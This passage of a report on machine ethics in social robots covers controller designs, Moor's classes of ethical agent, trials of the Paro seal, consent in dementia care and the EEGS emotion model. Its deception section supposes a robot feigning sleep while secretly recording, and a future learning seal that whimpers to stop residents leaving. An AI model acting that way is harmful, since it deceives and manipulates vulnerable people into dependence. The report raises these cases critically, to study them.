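# Machine ethics in the control systems of social robots: pre-programmed and situation-dependent behaviour

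## What social robots are and how their behaviour is controlled

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or displays of emotion. Examples include Kismet, an early machine for experiments in sociability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and AIBO, a small robot pet sold by Sony. Others keep old people company in care homes or talk with children. A welding arm in a car factory is not a social robot, even when people work beside it, because its job does not depend on how they interpret its actions.

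A social robot comforts someone, obeys, refuses or pleads because its control architecture selected that behaviour. A control architecture is the arrangement of components that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Machine ethics studies how to make machines act on moral considerations, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use them. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes it from the older field of computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers.

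The moral decisions can concern everyday matters. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) lists several questions from the care of the elderly. How often, and how insistently, should a system remind someone to drink or take medicine? If a person has not moved for a while, how long should the system wait before it alerts relatives or a medical service? Should it watch her all the time, and what should happen to the data? In each case, her health, her privacy, her wish to run her own life and her family's worries may conflict.

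### Goals, tasks and actions

Engineers have proposed many designs for robot controllers, but Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) point out in *An architecture for ethical robots* that most fit a three-level model. The top level sets long-term goals; in their example, the goal is to deliver a package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns the tasks into movements, such as raising the arm to the doorknob and turning the wrist joint. The levels differ in how abstract they are and how much time they cover.

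A social robot's goal might be to keep a resident company until supper, its tasks to greet her and hold a conversation, and its actions to turn its head and play a sentence at a certain volume. A moral objection can apply at any of these levels. Someone may object to the goal of waking her for her tablets, even if the robot is gentle, or to an action such as gripping her arm, which may hurt her whatever the goal. Some designers therefore add an ethical layer, a separate component that checks proposed actions against moral rules before the robot carries them out.

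The model is a simplification. Behaviour-based robots, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks championed, typically have only the equivalent of the action level. Their local sensors and processors trigger simple behaviours directly, without first building an internal representation of the robot's surroundings (Wallach, 2007, *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*). Such a robot might look attentive to a person even though its controller contains no goal that concerns her.

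### Two questions inside one contrast

Robots differ in who or what fixed the link from input to behaviour (a programmer, a body of training data, or the robot's own experience) and in how much of the situation affects which behaviour is selected. People often conflate these two differences when they divide robots into those with pre-programmed behaviour and those that respond to the situation.

A cash machine shows how the answers come apart. Programmers wrote its rules long before any customer arrived, and yet whether it pays out depends on the balance in this customer's account and on what she has already withdrawn that day. The opposite combination also exists. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a simple neural network to judge whether an act was acceptable from descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved". No person wrote the link from description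 to verdict, but a line of that sort was all the network had of the situation. (Wallach calls the results mixed.)

Vanderelst and Winfield make a similar separation within a single component, the one that predicts the results of a robot's actions. It can look up the results in a store of actions paired with outcomes, and those pairs may come from a programmer or from learning. It can also simulate what would happen, which takes more computation but can give a correct prediction for an input that is new to the robot.

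This report distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Pre-programmed behaviour is behaviour that people wrote, along with the conditions that trigger it, before the robot went into use. Situation-dependent behaviour is behaviour that the controller selects based on what the robot senses, predicts or remembers about the person and the moment. Learned behaviour follows a link between input and response that came from training data or experience and that no person wrote. These kinds overlap, since a written rule that uses a great deal of information about the situation produces behaviour that is both pre-programmed and situation-dependent. People can also write a rule without foreseeing what it will produce. Misselhorn gives the example of a chess program, which plays far better than the people who wrote its procedure and makes moves they cannot always anticipate.

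### A constructed example: the weeping resident

In an invented case, an old woman sits crying in the day room of a care home. A robot stands two metres away. It has a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a soft, movable head.

Suppose a robot runs a fixed script. When its microphone picks up a sound that matches crying, it tilts its head and plays the sentence "Don't be sad, I'm here." It would do this if a woman nearby had lost her husband, if she were laughing until she cried, or if the sound came from the television. A programmer decided in advance that the robot should soothe anyone who weeps near it.

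A programmer can also write a rule with several inputs. If a visitor is with the woman, the robot keeps quiet. If she is alone at night, it calls a nurse. If she has told it to go away within the last hour, it moves off, unless she has fallen. All of this is pre-programmed, and it may well look tactful. With five yes-or-no inputs, such a rule can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 situations. With twenty, it can distinguish more than a million, so the programmer will have written a handful of conditions without considering most of the combinations they cover. Allen and colleagues call the result "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as events stay within the general constraints its designers predicted. The rule also depends on a recogniser to identify inputs such as "weeping" or "visitor" from pictures and sound. If engineers trained that recogniser on data, the written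 rule relies on a learned link between those signals and its inputs.

A controller that predicts outcomes needs no line about weeping at all. It draws up candidate actions, runs each through a model and compares the results. If it predicts by simulation, it needs a model of the robot's own controller, a model of the human's behaviour and a model of the world, according to Vanderelst and Winfield. It also needs a way to score what comes out. Say that the score of an action *a* is

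S(*a*) = −D(*a*) − λN(*a*),

where D is the woman's predicted distress ten minutes later, N is the number of people who will learn that she was crying, and λ is the weight on her privacy. If the robot does nothing, the model predicts a distress of 6 and nobody learns of it, so the score is −6. If it fetches a nurse, the model predicts a distress of 3 and one person learns of it, so the score is −3 − λ. With λ = 2 the robot fetches the nurse, and with λ = 4 it leaves the woman alone. The robot selects its behaviour on the spot, but somebody chose λ beforehand, and that number is a moral judgement about privacy. The predictions are a weak point too. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that a general and reliable model of human behaviour is a daunting challenge, though they think models for particular settings may suffice. A model of how people walk down corridors would be of little help with grief.

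With a model trained beforehand, no person writes the rule or the score. The developers might collect thousands of recordings of carers with distressed people and use an algorithm to adjust a network until its output resembles what the carers did. They then freeze the network and install it in the robot. The network may take in the woman's posture, her words, the time and the last conversation, so its responses depend on fine details of the situation. But if the recorded carers tended to hush people, the robot will tend to hush her, and a nurse who dislikes this cannot ask for a line to be deleted, because no single line produces the behaviour. The developers made their moral choices when they decided whom to record and what to count as a good imitation.

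Finally, suppose the model keeps learning from this resident. The robot plays a dance tune and she stops crying within a minute. The controller records a success and becomes slightly more likely to play the tune. By the end of the month, the robot plays it to her whenever she cries, and to nobody else. She and the nurses who left the robot with her have helped shape this behaviour without meaning to. But the developers still chose to count the end of crying as success, even though she could stop crying without being comforted.

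Writers on robot ethics disagree about how much of a robot's behaviour towards people can be written in advance. The psychologist Bertram Malle claims in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that appropriate responses to people "cannot be pre-programmed", because human behaviour is too variable. The robot instead has to monitor how a person reacts to small changes and adjust. This is a convincing argument against fixed scripts but a much weaker one against written rules with many inputs, since such rules can include monitoring and adjusting. Malle adds that robots of the near future will have specific roles in limited settings, which reduces the number of norms each must learn. An article in Yale Scientific reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for simple machines, arguing that the designers of a robot caregiver can anticipate that a patient will refuse her medication and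 program the desired response directly. Wallach agrees about simple systems in limited contexts, but expects that as robots become more autonomous, designers will be unable to settle all of their behaviour in advance. The disagreement seems to depend mostly on how broad the robot's job is.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A controller can respond to fine details of a situation without taking its moral features into account. The philosopher James Moor offers a classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that helps make this distinction.

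An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is an example if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security. One of Moor's examples is the cash machine, which must check the funds and pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means that its mental states are about something. Normal adult humans are his prime example.

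Designers can also build vice into a machine. Misselhorn gives the example of the slot machine, which is designed to make people spend as much time and money as possible. An unchanged program can go from good to bad when the world around it changes. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by their last two digits and does no harm until the year 2000.

In the invented care home, the robot running the fixed script is an ethical impact agent and perhaps no more. The rule that keeps it quiet in front of visitors makes it an implicit ethical agent, because the programmer supplied the tact. The controller that weighs distress against privacy comes closest to an explicit ethical agent, because it represents both considerations and trades them off. The trained models are harder to classify. Moor allows that a machine might acquire ethical insight through the training of a neural network, but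 a network that imitates carers need not represent privacy as a consideration. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) requires only that an explicit agent have general principles, or act as if it had them, and adjust them to the situation. He also grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. If he is right, there is no sharp line between following a long written rule and reasoning morally.

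Critics have also found other parts of the scheme imprecise. Misselhorn argues that the two lower kinds do not really have agency, since their moral qualities come entirely from their designers. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and they doubt whether an autopilot is an agent of any sort. A more familiar objection is that nothing without consciousness can do ethics. Moor replies that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives the right information and processes it properly. The analogy is limited because ethics, unlike chess, has no agreed test of success. Moor proposes asking the robot for justifications and judging those.

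### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the usual classification of methods for building ethics into a machine comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of principles, such as utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and the software derives from it what to do in each case. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its moral dispositions by learning, by a process like child development, or by simulated evolution. A hybrid approach, as Misselhorn explains it, starts with a predefined framework of values and adapts it to particular contexts through learning.

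Top-down designers must enable the robot to apply general principles to particular cases. A robot with the principles "relieve suffering" and "respect privacy" must still work out whether calling the nurse breaches privacy, and how far ahead to trace the consequences, which have no natural end. It must also separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. The designers must also decide whether each principle is a hard constraint, which the robot may never violate, or a soft one, which it may stretch for the sake of something else. For example, a principle of leaving a person alone when she asks should be soft if she may fall.

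Malle's proposal for teaching robots norms begins bottom-up. A robot would watch human behaviour, or film and television because it lacks years of family life to learn from, and register how strongly people react when somebody breaks a pattern. People would also teach it rules by demonstration and speech. The norms would then constrain its planning. Misselhorn considers bottom-up methods risky for users, because such a system is hard to predict and its decisions are hard to reconstruct. She would confine these methods to the laboratory. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends written principles for contexts where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. That is sensible, but it leaves open how many of the ethical questions in a care home have such answers.

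These approaches differ over where the moral content comes from. They don't settle how much of the situation the controller takes into account, or whether anyone should use the result. As Moor observes, a robot may be competent to decide what a woman should eat next, but she would probably still prefer to decide for herself, with good reason.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The robot that keeps learning might play its dance tune an hour after the resident hears of her sister's death, and badly upset her. Who or what would be responsible?

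Anything that helped cause the upset is causally responsible for it, including the robot's action, the developers' choice of what to count as success, and the nurse's decision to leave the robot in the room. Moor is willing to hold robots responsible in this sense and then repair or reprogram them, without blaming them.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Misselhorn holds that it requires free will and intentionality, and that artificial moral agents therefore do not bear it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues cite, distinguish it from a weaker notion, moral accountability. An agent is morally *accountable* for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing is open to moral judgement. To be morally *responsible*, the agent must also have the right intentional states. By that standard, the robot could be accountable for the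 tune, but only people could be responsible for it.

Legal responsibility falls on whoever local law requires to pay or face a penalty, which may be someone nobody would blame. In 2007, Wallach expected that those who develop and sell intelligent machines would bear this responsibility for some time, and that operators would share it. He noted that many different parties make the components of a complex machine, so it can be extremely difficult to establish whose component was at fault after a failure. He recalled the time and expense it took to trace the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to its O-rings. He predicted that companies would stress this difficulty and press for no-fault insurance, and even for legal status for machines, to limit their own obligations.

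The five controllers in the care home spread these responsibilities differently. Whoever wrote the fixed script chose that sentence for that trigger and can explain why, but nobody chose the dance tune for a bereaved woman. Some philosophers fear that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone is harmed and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. But people may also be unable to predict what a machine will do when a person wrote its every rule. Allen and colleagues noted in 2006 that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and that possibly none of them fully understands how it will respond to new inputs.

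We therefore need to ask two questions about actual robots. Can designers build ethics into a control system, or only the results of their own moral choices? Does how the controller selects behaviour change who is responsible for it?

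## Paro, a robot seal with built-in emotional responses

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, with white artificial fur over its sensors and motors. Takanori Shibata and colleagues at AIST, a national research institute in Japan, developed it as a substitute for the animals that visit patients in hospitals and care homes. Many institutions refuse real animals for fear of allergies, infections and bites. Paro is a good first case because people programmed almost all of its behaviour. Its developers also claim that it learns, and how much it learns affects who can be said to have chosen its behaviour.

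### What Paro senses and how it responds

*Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, by Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004), describes in detail the controller of an earlier model than the one used in the later trials. Sensors under the fur pick up touch, light, sound and posture. Eight motors move the eyelids, eyes, neck and flippers. Paro cannot crawl, and it makes seal noises instead of speaking.

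Some of Paro's behaviour is a direct reaction, such as turning its head towards a sudden loud sound. Some follows a daily rhythm, so that it acts sleepy at certain hours. The rest depends on internal states that, in the developers' words, "can be named with words indicating emotions". Each state has a numerical level that changes when Paro is handled and decays with time. One layer of the controller uses these levels to pick a pose or movement from a set that the developers wrote. A second layer sets how fast and how many times Paro performs it.

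Wada and colleagues claim that this finite set of patterns yields an infinite number of behaviours. That is true in the sense that the patterns can vary continuously. The second layer also shifts the balance between reacting and acting unprompted. This is meant to gain people's attention, and it makes Paro hard to predict.

Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal* lists surprise, happiness and anger among the emotions that Paro expresses by blinking and moving its head and limbs. These emotions are simulated, meaning that the robot displays them with no claim that it feels anything. Paro's mechanism is much simpler than the emotion models in some later robots, which evaluate events against goals and standards.

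None of Paro's internal states represents how the person feels. A woman who strokes the seal while crying silently gives it much the same input as one who strokes it contentedly. If Paro comforts the crying woman, it does so because its designers expected people to find comfort in a warm, furry object that responds to stroking. In Moor's classification, Paro is at most an implicit ethical agent, since its designers did all the moral thinking.

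### How far Paro learns

JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, a profile of the manufacturer, states that Paro recognises about 50 words and can learn a new name. Japan Spotlight's *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"* (2007), written by the developers, mentions that Paro uses artificial intelligence to learn names and actions. The 2004 description specifies reinforcement learning, in which a machine adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Stroking counts as positive and beating as negative, and the controller assigns values to links between stimulation and behaviour.

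A common textbook rule for such learning is

V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the current value of a behaviour in response to a stimulus, r is the reward that follows and α is the speed of learning. Suppose that Paro lifts its head at the sound of a voice and that this response starts with a value of 0. With r = 1 for a stroke and α = 0.1, ten strokes in a row bring the value to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and Paro lifts its head more often. The developers still wrote the movement and chose the reward.

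When several people share Paro, its learning reflects the average of how they treat it. In a care home where four out of five people stroke Paro and the fifth hits it (r = −1), the value in this example would hover around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Paro would then respond to all five in the same way, unless it could tell them apart. Wada and colleagues describe Paro as adapting to the preferences of its owner, but a shared robot has no single owner. Paro's repertoire is pre-programmed, its selection of behaviour depends on the situation, and it mostly learns which of its pre-programmed responses to favour.

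### What the behaviour adds to the body

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested the effects of Paro's behaviour separately from those of its body. They recruited 415 people with dementia, aged 60 or over, in 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia. They randomised whole homes because residents of the same home might otherwise come across another group's treatment. In nine homes, 138 residents received Paro; in ten, 140 received the same seal with its robotic functions off; and in the other nine, 137 had their usual care.

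Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the seal to each resident in the first two groups, with a set introduction, and took it back after 15 minutes. During that time, residents could do what they liked with it. According to Moyle and colleagues, earlier studies had used a person to encourage interaction, which made it hard to tell the robot's effect from the helper's.

Research assistants coded video recordings for how long residents looked at the seal, talked, and showed agitation or various emotions. Care staff also rated agitation on a 14-item questionnaire. The table gives the results after ten weeks as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

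| Outcome | Paro compared with the switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | no seal to look at |
| Positive talk while engaged with the seal | 0.29 more | no seal to engage with |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | no significant difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | no significant difference | 0.12 less |
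| Agitation in staff ratings | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The robotic functions made people look at the seal more and talk a little more, but did not make them significantly happier or calmer than the switched-off seal did. In the first week, people showed clearly more pleasure with Paro than with the switched-off seal (0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. The staff ratings are weak evidence because many staff did not complete the questionnaire.

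A possible harm was that residents with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care in week 1 (0.20) and week 5 (0.26). When the researchers reviewed the videos, they found that the anger came from a small group and was not aimed at the seal. Some people disliked the interruption, some were annoyed that other residents kept handling Paro, and some were angry when the assistant took it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

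Switching Paro off removes its movement, sounds, reactions to touch and learning all at once, so controller designers cannot learn from this trial whether responsive behaviour matters. Testing this would have required a fourth group with a seal that moved and cooed at random, whatever anyone did to it. The trial shows that an active seal holds attention better than a still one, but any movement might have the same effect. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy can be used instead when money is short, and that Paro should not replace staff time.

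Later work has not made the case for Paro much stronger. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared one and three hours a week with Paro over a month in six Japanese group homes. Staff put the seal on a table in the common room and otherwise did not intervene. Among the 85 residents in the analysis, the burden reported by caregivers fell by 3.29 points more in the three-hour group (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The 1.98-point difference in the severity of residents' symptoms was not statistically significant.

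This evidence is weak. The trial had no group without Paro, and the COVID-19 pandemic ended it well short of its target of 147 participants. The three-hour group also began with a much lower burden score, 5.8 against 9.5. The ratings came from a chief care worker in each home, who almost certainly knew how often Paro was used. Shibata, Paro's designer, co-wrote the paper.

Kim and Jeon, in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants. Of the seven kinds of outcome they pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and apathy, improved significantly. The standardised effect was 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84, but it lost significance in five of the six checks that each left out one trial. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall,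 ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so using the robots in another care home might bring no benefit or even some harm. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of this result as low and of the other six as very low, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use. The review covers humanoid robots as well as Paro, and children as well as old people, so its results are not specific to Paro.

### Consent when a person cannot sign

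The people most likely to receive Paro often cannot give informed consent. In Queensland, the researchers got written consent from residents who could give it and from the next of kin of those who could not, then asked each resident for verbal assent at every session with a seal. In the Japanese trial, families or guardians gave written consent, staff also asked the residents where possible, and anyone who showed an aversion to Paro dropped out.

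Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, argue that signed consent is the wrong test for whether someone can take part in research. They draw on two studies in Canadian care homes, one with Paro and ten people with dementia, and the other with 36 residents and Lovot, a wheeled robot that follows people around and seeks hugs. One of their cases is Mr Lee, who has advanced dementia and no relative to sign for him. Ordinary research rules would exclude him, so he would miss any benefit the robot might bring.

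Hung and colleagues propose treating consent as a continuing process. A care aide who knew one resident noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others were with the robot, and she argued for including him. During the sessions, staff and researchers watched for signs of refusal, such as turning away, and signs of pleasure, such as reaching out to touch the robot. Hung and colleagues concede that people can misread such cues.

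Lovot is also designed to approach residents and respond to affection so that they smile and reach out. Carers who take a smile as consent are therefore relying on a reaction that the designers set out to produce. A smile is still good evidence that a resident enjoys the robot's company, but it is poor evidence about what they take the robot to be, or whether they would mind if they knew what it was. Refusal is easier to interpret, since the designers did not build the robot to make people turn away.

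Excluding people can also wrong them. In one home, the staff who introduced Paro invited only residents who spoke English, although people need little language to interact with the seal. Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, used to watch from the side. When a researcher finally invited her to pet Paro, she hugged and kissed it, and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. After the research project ended, the team found that staff at a home had left Paro with residents unsupervised. The team was not worried about safety, but Hung and colleagues saw a risk that the robot would replace human company.

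### The argument that such robots deceive

A resident may enjoy the seal's company because she mistakenly thinks it is fond of her. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?*, a 2006 essay on robots in aged care, that this kind of mistake makes robot companionship unethical. People want others to care for them, not just to feel cared for, and a robot doesn't care about anyone. Those who gave the resident a robot to please her have therefore relied on her mistake, and the Sparrows did not think her being happier makes this acceptable. They also expected care homes to use robots to reduce human contact, which they would object to even if nobody were deceived.

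Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey took a less absolute view in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), which weighed six concerns about robots in elderly care against the possible benefits. The concerns included deception, infantilisation, privacy and the loss of human contact. The worry about infantilisation is that carers demean adults by giving them toys. Hung and colleagues encountered this worry in a man who found his mother's session with Paro childish and embarrassing. She was enjoying herself, and he came to respect her choice after talking with his siblings.

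The Queensland trial weakens one premise of the Sparrows' argument, because if a still seal does about as well as an active one for a resident's mood, much of the comfort does not depend on simulated affection. The finding also weakens the defence of Paro, because the behaviour that might deceive people mainly gains their attention, which leaves a care home with less lasting benefit to weigh against any deception. However, the trial did not measure what residents believed, and some may have mistaken even the still seal for a living animal.

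A common reply to the Sparrows is that users know Paro is a robot and play along. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, in *Social Robots, Fiction, and Sentimentality* (2016), compared feelings for robot pets with feelings for characters in fiction. A man who weeps at a character's death in a play does not believe that the actress has died. If residents treat Paro in the same way, they have no false belief and nobody has deceived them. Mrs Zhang may have talked to Paro as people talk to a photograph.

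This reply works for many users but is weakest for people with advanced dementia. In the Queensland trial, residents in the Paro group scored on average 6.5 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function. To play along, a person has to remember that the seal is a machine while treating it as an animal, and someone may manage this one day but not another. Hung and colleagues suggest that some people with dementia may need reminding that Paro is a machine. Yet a reminder could spoil an innocent pleasure, and carers might have to repeat it every time the person forgot. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, 2023) found discrepancies between the ethical intuitions of people who work in care and the existing philosophical arguments.

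### Danaher's three kinds of deception

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that critics have run different things together under the word "deception". In *Robot Betrayal*, an article of 2020, he distinguishes three kinds according to what the robot's signal misrepresents:

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A care robot might tell a resident that her daughter is on her way when she isn't.
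- *Superficial state deception* concerns an inner state or ability that the robot lacks. Paro's happy wriggle belongs here, if it deceives at all.
- *Hidden state deception* concerns an ability that the robot has and conceals. An imaginary seal that closed its eyes as if asleep while it recorded the conversation would be an example.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most troubling kind and thinks it should be called betrayal, because the robot's friendly appearance serves a purpose unknown to the user. He denies that superficial state deception is really deception, based on a position he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, nobody can observe another being's inner states directly, so we must judge people and robots alike by their outward behaviour. If a robot consistently behaved as though it cared, we would have no better evidence for calling its caring false.

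Danaher's defence suits a robot with a rich and consistent repertoire better than it suits Paro, which has only a few movements. Paro responds to being stroked but does nothing for a woman who is too sad to stroke it, so it would soon fail a behavioural test. We also have evidence besides its behaviour, since its developers have described internal numbers that rise and fall with handling. Danaher can answer that a description of neurons would not show that a person feels nothing either. Even if Paro's wriggle is not deception in his sense, a resident who concludes from it that the seal will miss her still believes something false.

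### Who deceives, and whether a more responsive seal would be worse

Paro does not intend to mislead people, because nothing in its controller represents what they believe. If deception requires intention, only the people around the robot could be deceiving anyone. The developers meant Paro to seem lifelike, and Wada and colleagues wrote openly that physical contact with such a robot stimulates our affection. But they also published how it works, and someone can want a toy to look alive without wanting its owner to think that it is. Care staff may come closer to deceiving when they introduce Paro. In the Japanese trial, they announced that Paro was here, as they might announce a visitor, and an hour later that it was time to put Paro away, as they might say of a toy.

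The Sharkeys later argued, in *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!*, that deception can occur without anyone intending to deceive. On their account, a robot deceives when its appearance and behaviour create a false belief, and the deception is wrong when it does harm. This seems a more useful test for a care home than one based on intent, because good intentions don't protect a resident who trusts the seal too much. People are still responsible, since the developers can foresee the likely mistakes and the staff can see whether a particular resident is making them.

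On the Sparrows' argument, a more responsive controller would not increase the wrong done to a woman who mistakenly thinks a robot loves her. It would, however, convince more people that the robot loves them, including some who now only pretend to believe it. On Danaher's view, the improvement might count in the robot's favour, since it would behave more like something that cares. The Sharkeys' test depends on the illusion's effects, such as whether a resident's family visits less because she seems to have company.

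A seal that learns poses a different risk. Suppose a future seal had a much larger repertoire and learned which sounds kept each resident from putting it down. It might start to whimper whenever a resident tried to leave for supper, a habit that no designer chose, like the dance tune in the invented care home. She might find it hard to leave even if she knew the seal was a machine, because this kind of emotional dependence does not require a false belief. A Chinese proposal would limit such dependence by law.

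## A robot that judges which emotion it may show

Paro displays whatever emotion its internal levels produce. If a confused elderly resident hits the seal, it may respond with anger, and no component checks whether that response is suitable. In *The Essence of Ethical Reasoning in Robot-Emotion Processing*, Ojha, Williams and Johnston (2017) describe the Ethical Emotion Generation System (EEGS), software that includes such a check. It computes several emotions in response to an event, then selects one for the robot to express. Their motivating example is a very young child who kicks a robot for no reason. A loud, angry reply would be believable but might harm the child, so they would prefer the robot to express disappointment.

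The idea of deriving a robot's expressions from internal states goes back at least to Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s and described in *Emotion and Sociable Humanoid Robots* (2003). Its controller had three drives, for company, stimulation and rest, and each drifted away from its target level unless somebody met the need. These drives, together with what Kismet sensed, activated several emotion processes, and the most active one controlled the face. If someone waved a toy too close, Kismet pulled back. The controller did not check whether an expression was right for the person in front of it.

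### From an event to an emotion

According to appraisal theory in psychology, an emotion results from how someone evaluates an event. In *EEGS*, Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2020) give the example of a family that wanders onto a nudist beach and feels embarrassed, while a young couple in the same situation laughs. EEGS mostly follows Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins's version of the theory, in which people evaluate events against their goals, other people's acts against their standards, and those people themselves according to their attitudes towards them.

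The earlier appraisal model FLAME evaluates events with if-then rules. FAtiMA, another earlier model, uses appraisal rules that its designers write for a particular scenario, so a new setting needs new rules. Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2017) wanted to avoid this in *A Domain-Independent Approach of Cognitive Appraisal Augmented by Higher Cognitive Layer*, so EEGS starts from a single number, between −1 and +1, for how good or bad an act is in its context.

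In the 2020 account, that number comes from survey respondents, whose scores put a greeting at 0.31, being ignored at −0.17 and a kick at −0.74. The robot doesn't feel the kick or work out that kicking is bad. EEGS computes seven appraisal variables from the score, which the table calls *e*, and from its stored records.

| Variable | What it measures | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conduciveness (GC) | How far the event helps one goal | See the formula below |
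| Desirability (D) | The effect on all the robot's goals | The average of GC over all goals |
| Praiseworthiness (P) | How the act compares with the robot's standards | *a* × abs(*e*), positive if a standard approves of the act and negative if it disapproves; *a* is the strength of that standard |
| Appealingness | How favourable the robot's record of the person is | A stored value from −1 to +1 |
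| Deservingness | Whether the target deserved the act | *e* if the robot is the target; otherwise *e* adjusted for the target's past conduct |
| Familiarity | How well the robot knows the person | A stored distance, from 0 (close) to 1 (stranger) |
| Unexpectedness (U) | How far the act departs from the person's past behaviour | abs(average past score − *e*) |

Each goal also has a score, *g*, and a height, *h*, which is its distance from the top of a tree of goals. The formula for goal conduciveness is

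GC = 1 − abs(|*g*| − |*e*|)/*h* if *g* and *e* have the same sign, and

GC = abs(|*g*| − |*e*|)/*h* − 1 if they have opposite signs.

If only one of the two is zero, GC is minus the size of the other divided by *h*.

EEGS then turns the appraisals into intensities for eight emotions: joy, distress, appreciation, reproach, gratitude, anger, liking and disliking. (The 2020 version adds feeling happy or sorry for someone else.) Joy and distress are simply D × *w*, where the weight *w* is positive for joy and negative for distress. Reproach combines two appraisals:

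reproach = (P × *w*₁)^(1 − U × *w*₂), when P × *w*₁ is positive.

Surprise intensifies reproach because it lowers the exponent, and raising a fraction to a smaller power makes it larger. Anger uses the same expression and adds a desirability term, D × *w*₃. Appreciation and gratitude are the positive counterparts of reproach and anger. Liking and disliking depend on appealingness and familiarity.

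The weights depend on the robot's personality and mood:

*w* = *f*₁O + *f*₂C + *f*₃E + *f*₄A + *f*₅N + *f*₆M.

The letters O, C, E, A and N stand for openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and M is the current mood. A learning algorithm sets the factors *f* by repeatedly reducing the difference between the computed intensities and those in the training data. Somebody still has to choose the robot's personality, and Ojha and colleagues suggest a conscientious one for a personal trainer, which may need to show disappointment at a skipped routine, and an agreeable one for emotional support.

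Their formulas can be applied to the kick, using the survey's score of −0.74 and otherwise illustrative numbers. Suppose a boy called Ben has greeted the robot once and ignored it once. His average past score is 0.07, so the kick has an unexpectedness of 0.81. The robot has one goal, with a score of 0.5 and a height of 1, so desirability is 0.24 − 1 = −0.76. The robot has a standard of strength 0.8 against Ben kicking it, which makes praiseworthiness −0.59. With *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 0.5, reproach is 0.59^0.595, or about 0.73. With *w*₃ = −0.2, anger is 0.73 + 0.15 = 0.88. If the weight for distress is −0.8, distress is 0.61. A robot that expressed its strongest emotion would now show anger towards Ben.

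Some of these formulas give odd results. In this example, an act scored at −0.5 would have a desirability of −1 and so count as worse for the robot's goal than the kick. If Ben had always greeted the robot, the kick's unexpectedness would be 0.31 + 0.74 = 1.05, above Ojha and colleagues' stated maximum of 1. These faults look fixable, but they matter because the ethics module receives whatever intensities the appraisal stage produces.

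### How the ethics module selects one

The module works with a list of standards about who may express which emotion to whom. One might record that the robot should not express anger to John, with a strength of 0.75. Another might record that Paul may express anger to David, with a strength of 0.9. For each active emotion, the module takes all the standards about expressing it to the person present, counts approvals as positive and disapprovals as negative, and averages them. Ojha and colleagues call the result the coefficient of standard, CoS:

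CoS = (sum of signed strengths)/(number of standards).

In the paper's example, the robot should not be angry with John (0.8), may be angry with Paul (0.25) and should not be angry with David (0.5). The coefficient for anger is (−0.8 + 0.25 − 0.5)/3 = −0.35.

The module then calculates how strong the emotion is. Each type of emotion has a fixed degree of pleasantness or unpleasantness, which comes from psychologists' maps of emotion words: 1.0 for joy, −0.81 for distress, −0.89 for reproach and −0.96 for anger. Multiplying this degree by the intensity gives the quantified emotion, QE. The coefficient of ethics, CoE, is

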